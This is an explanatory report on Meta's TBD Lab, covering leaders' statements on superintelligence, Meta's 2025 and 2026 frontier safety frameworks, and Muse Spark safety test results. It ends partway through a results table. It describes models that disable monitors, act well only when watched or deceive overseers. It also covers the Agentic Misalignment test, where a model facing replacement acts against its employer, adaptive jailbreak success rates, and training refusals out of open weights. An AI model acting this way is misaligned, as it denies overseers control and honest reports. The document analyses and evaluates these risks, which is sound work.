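# AI safety at Meta's TBD Lab: its rules, its tests, its leaders' statements and outside ratings

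## TBD Lab and what its leaders say about superintelligence

TBD Lab is the team that builds Meta's most advanced language models. It is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in an internal memo on 30 June 2025. The division took in Meta's existing AI research and product teams, and Zuckerberg added a new lab to develop the next generation of models, as Goldman reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025). He hired Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer to run the division. Wang had led Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and he joined Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with that company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined him to lead the work on products. The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had recruited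 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta was trying to catch up with its main rivals after its disappointing Llama 4 models left it behind, according to Urwin in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. On 19 August 2025, the company split the new division into four teams. TBD Lab, led by Wang, took charge of the language models. FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, kept the long-term projects. Products and Applied Research worked on building the models into Meta's apps, and MSL Infra handled the computing infrastructure. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs across the three teams other than TBD Lab.

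The first model from the reorganised division, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It handles text and images and runs the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Version 1.1 followed in July. Urwin still listed TBD Lab by name in April 2026, but press coverage of Wang in November identifies him by the division. Meta's public safety documents also come from the division as a whole, so nearly everything outsiders can learn about safety at TBD Lab is evidence about MSL or Meta.

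Four terms recur in what Meta's leaders say. Superintelligence usually means an AI that far surpasses humans in virtually every domain, though Goldman notes that the term has no agreed formal definition. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, which speeds up progress. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) treats the belief that this loop is close as one of the views that now define the AI safety community.

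### Wang's argument

On Sunday 22 November 2026 Wang, who also has a formal say over which models Meta releases, published a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". It drew more than 8 million views in half a day, by a count cited in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Wang based his argument on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced the proof with the company's model, Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked it when Wang wrote, but five days later VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified.

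Wang argued that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and said his professors at MIT used to tell him that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field are easier. Prokerala's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports this argument, along with Wang's view that raw intelligence had already stopped being the bottleneck by December 2024. He bases that date on AI results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, because he thinks its hardest questions demand more sheer thought than the daily work of the most advanced engineers. He says AI is still limited by specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. From this he concluded that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research.

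That last step is the weakest, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line with little computation, whereas testing an idea about training often requires training a model, which takes time and chips. Wang concedes that experiments and feedback are separate obstacles, but they would set the pace of recursive self-improvement, so the concession weakens his argument more than it first appears. Alpöge also guided Claude through the proof, and VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but less direct evidence about a model running a research programme alone. To support the trend, Wang also cited two years of advances in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns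 humanity must rethink control* (2026).

He then made two claims about control, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. The first is that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", though a developer could constrain the process. The second is that it is equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than people in every field. This second claim applies to the finished system, however carefully its makers developed it. Kanchwala, in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports a related point, that superintelligence could push research forward faster than people can understand or monitor.

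Wang criticized what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open question is how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He did not conclude that Meta should stop, but he wanted technology that gives everyone more agency, and said this would require the whole industry to act in "meaningfully different" ways from its default path.

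Wang's post told the industry to leave its default path, but the passages that the press quoted were general, saying that companies should put safety, alignment and security alongside progress. He was more specific in a follow-up, after Jon Favreau, formerly Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called on elected officials to stop the laboratories. Wang replied that the path was not inevitable, and said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" in place. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months, and to Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people rather than on recursive self-improvement. Meta says it already does or favours all of these things, so the reply contained no new commitment.

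### The 2025 paper and the quarrel over "handover"

In March 2025, three months before joining Meta, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper is mainly about states. Its best-known idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, no country bids for AI dominance because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking the data centres. The paper also recommends that governments keep AI capable of building weapons away from rogue actors while strengthening their own economies and militaries. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi argued that even a sceptic about extinction should care about superintelligence, because its imminent arrival threatens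 the power of everyone who is not developing it.

Wang's 2026 post repeats some of this, above all the belief that superintelligence is near and that nobody is ready for it, but the remedy has changed. In 2025 the restraint on a reckless developer was to come from rival governments with the means to wreck its project. In 2026 Wang appealed to the developers' own judgment and wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". Both views could be right, and an executive has obvious reasons not to dwell on the bombing of data centres. But self-restraint is a weaker safeguard than deterrence if it lasts only as long as the leaders choose it.

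Three days after the post, Wang's line about a handover became part of a wider dispute. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Wang alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither man had named Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering free will absurd. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he distinguished between two meanings of "handover". He thinks letting AI govern is a terrible idea, but has mixed views on letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also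 accepted that limits may be needed on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI.

Amodei and Wang are closer on that last point than the headlines suggest. Wang objects to unconstrained self-improvement, and Amodei is open to constraining it. If "handover" covers delegated tasks as well as government, Meta is pursuing it too, since Zuckerberg promises every user an agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances.

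### Zuckerberg's position

In a 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with companies that, as he saw it, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta would instead give each person an AI to help them pursue their own goals. In 2024 he had called open-source AI "the path forward", but in the letter, Urwin notes, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also said that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its models improving themselves.

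The second stage was Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life and that history has produced no single objective answer, so neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts in charge of one should decide for everybody. In his view, limiting AI to a few people because it is dangerous would concentrate power to an extreme degree, and hoping that an absolute power will turn out benevolent has gone badly in the past. He concludes that it is safer to spread superintelligence widely and let each person direct it. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power.

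This is a good argument against a monopoly, but it is a weaker answer to the other dangers. If a model does not reliably do what its user intends, giving everyone a copy multiplies the problem, and Wang's doubt about controlling a vastly smarter system applies to each copy. Wide distribution also conflicts with the concern Wang shared with Hendrycks and Schmidt in 2025 about dangerous capabilities reaching rogue actors. Access also gives users only part of the power that Zuckerberg wants to balance. When someone uses a model on Meta's servers, Meta still decides what the model will do, at what price, and whether it stays available. Open weights would give users more of that control, which is why the caution in the 2025 letter matters, even if that caution is justified.

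Zuckerberg addressed alignment in a post on 15 September 2026, while leaders at other laboratories were calling for a slower pace. He argued, according to Kanchwala's summary in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, that people will not adopt agents that act against their intentions, so laboratories that neglect alignment will lose to competitors that work on it. Companies also face heavy liability if their models cause harm. On this view, developers already have reasons to make AI safe and do not need to halt work on capabilities until safety research catches up. Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta delaying Muse by several months to strengthen safety and security, without first asking other laboratories to do the same.

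### Does the incentive suffice?

A developer can want an aligned system without knowing how to build one. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argued this a year before Zuckerberg's post in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right, every developer already has the strongest possible incentive to build an aligned system, since its own staff would die with everyone else, but still lacks a technique for doing so.

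The two mechanisms that Zuckerberg relies on, customer pressure and legal liability, also work least well where the stakes are highest. Customers can punish only the misbehaviour they notice. They will drop an agent that books the wrong flight, but they will keep using a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, until it does serious harm. Liability comes after the harm and cannot exceed what the company is able to pay. It should make Meta careful with private data, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that leaves no court to judge it, or one whose victims were never Meta's customers.

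The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that engineers develop technique through practice, which someone has to fund. Today's agents mostly fail in small ways that people can see and repair. A company with billions of users will meet those failures early and has a financial incentive to fix them, and its engineers can apply what they learn to the next model. A long pause would prevent much of that learning. The Muse delay also suggests that a laboratory will sometimes accept a real setback when no rule or agreement forces it to.

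The incentive argument fairly describes how products become reliable, but it is a poor reason to expect control over systems much more capable than the people checking them. It assumes that failures stay visible and that there will be another chance after each one. Wang finds control over such systems hard to imagine, and if he is right, customer demand will not produce it. Meta's incentives make it likely to spend money on alignment, but they are not evidence that the money will be enough. Zuckerberg needs such evidence to answer those who want capabilities to wait.

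### Holding Meta to its words

Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He is a competitor and was defending himself in the week after his company's stock-market debut, so his accusation is no more disinterested than their slogans. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions to AI feeds a public backlash, which gives them a commercial reason to reject the idea publicly. Wang may well be sincere, but apart from a few claims specific enough to check, his post is evidence only of what Meta's leadership wants to be known for.

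Zuckerberg and Wang both cite the Muse delay, but the reports of their remarks give neither the original release date nor the problem that Meta spent the extra months fixing. It is also unclear what Meta delayed, since Lichtenberg and Kanchwala both write of a model called Muse, although Muse Spark had been out since April. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* describes an extensive effort to make an agent safe before its release. That would fit Zuckerberg and Wang's account if Hatch and the delayed Muse are the same product, but this is unconfirmed. The delay probably happened, since a delay of several months would be a risky thing to invent. It is harder to say how much of it was for safety, because companies also postpone products that do not work yet.

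The promise about computing power is even looser. Kanchwala reports that Meta has committed the majority of its capacity to serving users. Wang, quoted by Giella, says Zuckerberg has "called for" all laboratories, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their capacity to it. Wang's version involves a larger share, which could mean 90% rather than 51%, but it describes a call rather than a commitment. Neither version makes clear how to count the ordinary training of the next Muse model, which is neither a service to users nor, on most definitions, recursive self-improvement. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, with most of the growth coming from AI infrastructure. A tenth of that spending would be about $14 billion, so Meta could keep Zuckerberg's promise to the letter and still put more into self-improving AI than most of its competitors could afford.

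## Meta's written rules for withholding a model

Since February 2025 Meta has published a written version of Wang's "rigorous processes". This framework describes what the company will do if tests suggest that one of its models could help cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key part of these policies is the "if-then commitment", in which the developer commits to taking a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability.

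Meta's framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company signed in May 2024 during an international AI summit in Seoul. Twelve developers have since published frameworks.

### From catastrophe to capability

Meta (2025) built its original Frontier AI Framework around six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each outcome had to meet four criteria. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to it, and the harm had to be devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible. The outcome also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost, or with that level of skill, using existing tools and resources. Finally, the damage had to be immediate or beyond remedy, which excluded harms that build up slowly. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent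 dangers rather than on "theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, and for each scenario it gave examples of the capabilities a model would need. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one of its scenarios, a small cell of such people gains enough scientific and practical ability to do complex chemical or biological work. The enabling capabilities included PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for someone without training.

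Meta would first test a model for the capabilities. If the model lacked them, Meta would continue training and monitoring it. If it had them all to a sufficient degree, Meta would test whether it could bring about the scenario. Each scenario covered an essential part of the route to a disaster, so Meta reasoned that a model unable to bring about the scenario could not cause the disaster. That reasoning holds for the routes Meta had thought of, but a model might make another route possible. Meta set no numerical pass marks because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to support them. Experts would weigh the evidence, and senior managers would make the final assessment.

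### When Meta would have stopped

The 2025 framework had three risk thresholds. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment setting. Meta labeled this level "Stop development". A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift, meaning that it made someone significantly better at key tasks in a scenario, but did not enable the whole scenario. Meta labeled this level "Do not release" and was to add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate. Meta could release a model at the "moderate" level.

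Even at the critical level, Meta would stop development only temporarily. It would add what safeguards it could and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would write them into the framework as new scenarios and classify the model again, possibly at a lower level. If it found none, it would not resume development until it had adequate safeguards.

The stop was also hard to trigger. Meta defined "uniquely enabling" as an essential, controlling factor, and added that a critical model was one without which the scenario would not occur. Taken literally, this exempts any developer whose rivals already have a comparable model, since an attacker could use theirs. The condition about the "proposed deployment context" gave Meta another way to avoid stopping. If a model was too dangerous to release with open weights, Meta could plan to offer it only through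 a monitored service, and the risk might then count as mitigable. That would often be the right decision, but it means Meta could build a very dangerous model without triggering its promise to stop.

In March 2025, seven weeks after publishing the framework, Meta narrowed it further without announcing the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of AI developers' frameworks, found that Meta had replaced the file but kept the same version number. The framework had originally covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only matched the most advanced ones. This was a large exemption for Meta, which was about to fall behind its rivals with Llama 4.

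### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026. It was still the latest version in the collection that Zhu assembled in September, and Meta has undertaken to update it at least every twelve months. The main changes in Meta's own change log are these:

| Subject | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of danger | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | "Substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
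| Critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Frontier model | Exceeds the most advanced models | More capable in a risk area, or comparable to a model already found dangerous, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Decision-makers | An unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
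| Promised documents | Model cards and research papers | Preparedness reports, internal-use risk reports and a model spec |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome. It does not explain how large a material factor must be, but the factor clearly need not be essential. The new definition of a frontier model also closes the gap that Meta opened in March 2025. A model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, even if competitors' models are further ahead.

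Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. Meta looks for the failure of two kinds of control rather than trying to list the catastrophes that might follow. One is the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, which Meta could lose if AI development outpaced its tests or if models behaved differently in tests than in use. The other is the ability to monitor a model in operation, which Meta could lose if a model disabled the monitors or learned to behave acceptably in front of them. This approach is sensible because many different disasters would require one of these failures. But a model's escape from its servers and people's gradual loss of the skill to supervise AI do not yet trigger any of the thresholds, and Meta still lists them as topics for further research.

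The promised documents differ in how much the public will see. Meta will publish a preparedness report with each open or closed frontier release, describing the risk tests, safeguards and reasons for the decision. It may redact trade secrets, and it sets no deadline beyond saying that publication should be "timely". For reports on models used internally by its own staff, Meta promises only to give summaries to relevant authorities "as appropriate". The model spec will be public and will describe how Meta wants its models to behave, including being honest and accepting shutdown. Meta has promised to test its models against the spec and publish the results, but the framework gives no date for the spec.

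In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, in line with the framework. In the corresponding 2026 passage, Meta still praises openness but no longer states that intention. This change is missing from the log, and it fits the more cautious tone of Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence.

### Weaker or stronger?

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published a day after the framework, calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", citing its wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and new reports. Zhu's count gives this claim some support. Of 81 material changes, 57 were new commitments, 13 strengthened an existing one and 11 weakened or removed one. Of the changes to existing commitments, 46% weakened or removed one, compared with 75% across all the revisions in the study of seven developers.

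Zhu also found that Meta's change log omitted 34 of the 81 changes and identified another 20 only vaguely. Meta was about as likely to leave out a strengthening as a weakening, so the omissions do not look like an attempt to hide bad news. Still, the log is a poor substitute for reading both versions. The count has limits because language models did much of the coding and nobody else coded the changes independently. It also gives every change equal weight, so deleting the promise to stop counts the same as a minor change to a procedure.

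Meta's label for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026, which is a much smaller retreat than it sounds. Zhu codes the change as a weakening, though one that also has elements of strengthening. One passage in the 2025 rules did say that Meta would not release a high-risk model externally. But the rules also called for reducing such a model's risk to moderate, the level at which release was allowed, and Meta described its thresholds as restricting release "until risks can be mitigated". The better reading is that Meta could always have released a high-risk model once its safeguards worked. In 2026 Meta also began requiring strong evidence that chemical and biological safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a release under the new rule. Meta rated the model high-risk in two areas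 before safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released it. It could probably have done the same under the old wording.

The main test for high models has changed less than Meta says in its log. Meta says it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" for both high and critical models, but in 2025 a model needed only to give significant uplift to rank as high. The new standard, being a material factor, is not obviously easier to meet. The rules now cover more models mainly because Meta has widened the definition of a frontier model and added loss of control as a risk.

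A model now counts as critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, even before anyone outside Meta has used it. This matters most for loss of control, because a model can deceive its overseers while it is still inside the company. Meta has also removed the step that let it rewrite the framework and move a paused model to a lower risk level.

The 2025 version of one cybersecurity scenario involved breaking into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art protection. The new version requires only a network with typical security for its kind, which a less capable model could breach, but it also requires the attack to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

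Meta's commitment at the critical level has lost the most clarity. In 2025 it wrote that if a model reached this level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply the measures in the table. The 2026 version keeps the measures but omits the promise to stop. Meta does say it will continue development only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which implies that it must still halt if the safeguards fail. However, the table sets a looser condition. It allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

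The change in wording matters because outsiders have to use the wording to hold Meta to account. Employees, journalists and regulators could recognise a failure to stop far more easily than they could show that Meta had misjudged an acceptable level of risk. This holds even if, as a defender of the change could say, only the wording is different because the old promise also lapsed once Meta found adequate safeguards. The change would also matter if Wang is right that people could hardly control a vastly smarter system, because Meta could not then validate safeguards for it and the remaining condition would forbid further development. If Meta expected to honour that condition, it would have had little reason to delete the word "stop".

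The 2026 framework therefore covers more, but its clearest promise is weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments in twelve developers' frameworks made it hard to predict decisions or establish whether a company had kept its word. The paper predates Meta's revision, but the new wording for critical models is also vague. The new reports should make Meta's reasoning easier to examine after a release, though they help outsiders less in predicting when Meta would refuse to go ahead.

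### Measuring danger against other AI

Meta's choice of baseline could decide whether a model counts as dangerous. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the new model while a control group uses existing resources, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. Under Meta's definition in both versions of the framework, the control group can use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. If a rival's model already gives a would-be attacker most of the help he needs, Meta's model may show little uplift even when it is just as useful.

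This is defensible if dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, because withholding one more source may protect nobody. But the comparison becomes unreliable when the models have different safeguards. A rival may offer its model through a service that refuses dangerous requests and bans users who keep making them, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. The baseline also rises with each release, so several developers could each add a small amount of risk without any of them finding that its own model had made a significant difference.

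Meta fixed part of this problem in 2026. Under the "net new" criterion, it now considers whether someone could bring about the outcome with existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the 2025 wording, an outcome could have dropped out of the framework once other companies' models made it achievable. Several cybersecurity scenarios now use a similar baseline, comparing the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, so it may still measure a model's contribution against a baseline that includes existing AI, even though it now chooses its catastrophic outcomes against a baseline without AI. Meta can avoid this inconsistency by comparing models with human experts, as it says it will do for chemical and biological risks where possible. It could remove the inconsistency altogether by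 giving the control group no AI or by reporting results against both baselines.

### Where "high" ends and "critical" begins

Meta now rates a model "high" if its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and "critical" if its continued development could. The categories overlap because most dangerous abilities exist before release. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says a critical model could contribute even before full deployment, including through internal use or the theft of its weights. But if a released model could help someone make a weapon, a thief with the same weights could presumably get the same help. The model's rating then depends on how likely Meta thinks a theft is, and the framework gives no threshold for that likelihood.

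A model can also be rated critical under the old test, which is met if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that it assigns thresholds before considering safeguards, since nobody can tell whether a risk is beyond mitigation without considering them. Meta also says that the security needed for a critical model is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need broad access to the model. That is a good argument for stopping development, so "Develop with Mitigations" is a strange label for the level.

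A critical rating restricts a model's development, while a high rating restricts only its deployment. Because the boundary between the two is so loose, Meta can rate a worrying model as high and keep training it while its engineers work on safeguards for release.

The security rules also have a weakness on theft. In both versions Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The first condition is reasonable, since no company can guarantee to keep out a determined state. The second lets Meta limit protection because of cost, even though critical models would do the most harm if stolen. The rule for high-risk models contains no such qualification. In 2025 Meta said that it would restrict access to a critical model to a small number of experts. It now promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls",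 which could mean the same thing or considerably less.

### Who decides

Under the 2026 framework, testing and mitigation are overseen by the Chief AI Officer, Wang, who also leads TBD Lab. He and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its threshold, and the director runs the assessments and prepares the reports under Wang's supervision. The framework is inconsistent about who makes the final decision. In one passage, either of them can approve a deployment, while in another the director handles deployments with Wang's approval. Under either version, Wang can approve the release of Meta's best models, which he is also responsible for producing.

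Naming Wang is an improvement on the anonymous leadership team of 2025, because people now know who is accountable for a bad decision. Wang also understands the models, and the Muse delay suggests that Meta's leaders will sometimes accept a late release. But a high or critical rating slows down his own division, which started behind its competitors. The director, who might be expected to resist him, works under his supervision and relies on him for staff, money and computing power. Meta's description of the two roles does not give the director a veto.

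Meta has checks outside the division. Every new launch must pass a company-wide risk review, an internal governance team periodically examines risk management, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta does not say that any of them must approve a model's risk threshold or can overturn Wang's judgment of it. Meta is also developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. Every report will go to the governance team, the director and Wang, including complaints about releases he approved.

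## What Meta's own tests and alignment work show

Meta first applied the 2026 framework to Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026, the same day it announced the framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests and the release decision in about 150 pages. Outsiders can use the report to check whether Meta followed its own rules, but they have to take most of the scores on trust because Meta chose the tests and ran most of them. Several scores are unflattering, which makes the others somewhat easier to believe.

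### From "high" to "moderate or lower"

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without alignment training to find out what the model could do unrestrained. Some chemistry and biology tests measured knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons work, and the model did much better than human experts on some of these. Specialists also wrote 44 tasks about obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points. Muse Spark reached that level on 67% of the chemical tasks, 50% of the biological tasks and 92% of the non-scientific ones.

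Meta rated the unprotected model "high" because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a threat scenario. The evidence was rough, since experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and where to set the pass mark, and another AI model graded the answers. But Meta ran the tasks without internet access or other tools, and it acknowledges that a full product would probably do better. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison scored about as well as Muse Spark, so Meta could have used its own definition of uplift to argue that its model added little to what anyone could already download. Instead, it based the rating mainly on absolute performance.

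Meta then added safeguards. The model refuses dangerous requests, and other systems deter users who keep trying and look for worrying patterns in their activity over time. Meta keeps most of the details secret to avoid helping people evade the safeguards, so the public evidence is mainly about refusals. The main test is BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts on dangerous biology from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Meta AI, the assistant that combines Muse Spark with these safeguards, refused 98.0% of them. The framework's illustrative minimum is 80%, and both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (about 75%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 60%) fell below it. Meta judged the residual risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

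The 98% figure describes how Meta AI handles direct requests, but the people Meta most needs to stop would disguise their requests and keep trying. Meta tried five fixed ways of disguising the BioTIER prompts, and Meta AI still refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of them. Meta's criteria for accepting the risk require only tests like these, in which the attack doesn't change when it fails. Meta had not yet tried attacks that adapt to the model's answers on chemical and biological topics. When it ran such attacks against Muse Spark's general content rules, they succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for weapons topics may be far lower, because Meta AI has extra protection there.

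Meta believed that Muse Spark might pose similar risks in helping well-resourced experts develop new biological weapons, but put off a full assessment until a future deployment required one. When Meta opened the next version to outside developers in July, the "high" rating it announced still covered only the two outcomes involving weapons comparable to known ones.

In its framework, Meta promises a "timely" report with each frontier release. On launch day, Meta presented the Muse Spark report as part of the release, and the 98% figure was already public when Fortune (2026) covered the model. But the report is dated 28 April, 20 days later. Meta may have revised an earlier version. If it did not, the public used the model for almost three weeks before anyone outside the company could examine Meta's reasons for releasing it.

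### Later versions

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026) covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta again rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. It did not repeat the hardest cybersecurity tests, because users could reach this mode only through a chat window, without the tools needed for an attack.

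Muse Spark 1.1 came out five weeks later, on 9 July, the date of both its evaluation report and Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. The main change was in cybersecurity. On Cybench, which tests whether a model can break into deliberately vulnerable systems, it solved 92.9% of the challenges at the first attempt, up from 65.4%. This time Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for cybersecurity before safeguards. That was cautious, because the model scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, which uses longer and more realistic attacks, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after adding safeguards for use by outside developers.

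Version 1.2 followed on 5 August and version 1.3 on 2 September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026), but it is unclear whether Meta published a preparedness report for either. Meta's launch post for version 1.3, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), links to a document on how the company ran its benchmarks. Meta held back the model's strongest reasoning mode for "additional safety testing", and IntuitionLabs lists that mode as available three days later.

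Version 1.3 probably counts as a frontier model under the framework, because the definition includes any model comparable to one that Meta has already found dangerous. In April, Meta promised further reports only for new contexts or for versions with "distinct risk profiles", but 1.3 is better at coding and at working alone, the abilities most relevant to cyberattacks, and Meta thought that the strongest mode needed more tests. Readers of the July report would most want to see the results of those tests.

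In the autumn Meta also described the safeguards in its agents, which act on a user's behalf. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains how the company's personal agent works, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers October's Muse Wonder models. An image file on Sheasha's page still has "hatch" in its name, which suggests that the delayed Muse is the Hatch agent whose safety work The Information described. If so, the delay that Zuckerberg and Wang often cite concerned this agent rather than a language model.

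The biggest change came on 15 October, when Meta released a version with open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model can run on two desktop computers. In April Meta had left out tests in which an attacker retrains the model, explaining that users had no access to the weights, but now they do. Meta also cannot monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, so two of the three kinds of protection it described in April do not apply there. The third is refusal, which an attacker can try to remove by retraining the model.

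Meta says it gave the open model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in a model card, a shorter document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It also named its rules the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but did not explain in the announcement whether the thresholds had changed along with the name. A late report matters less for a closed model, because Meta can still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards. The full report should come before an open model's release, because Meta cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

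### Are the loss-of-control limits demanding?

The framework gives illustrative limits for two tests of how a model tends to behave. MASK measures honesty under pressure. It asks neutrally to establish what the model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else and checks whether it lies. Agentic Misalignment, published by Anthropic in 2025, makes the model an agent in a fictional company and gives it a motive to act against its employer, such as the news that it will be replaced. Its score is the share of trials in which the model does something harmful. The table gives these scores and those for BioTIER.

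| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, % refused | At least 80 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| MASK, % honest | At least 40 | 89.1 | 82.5 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
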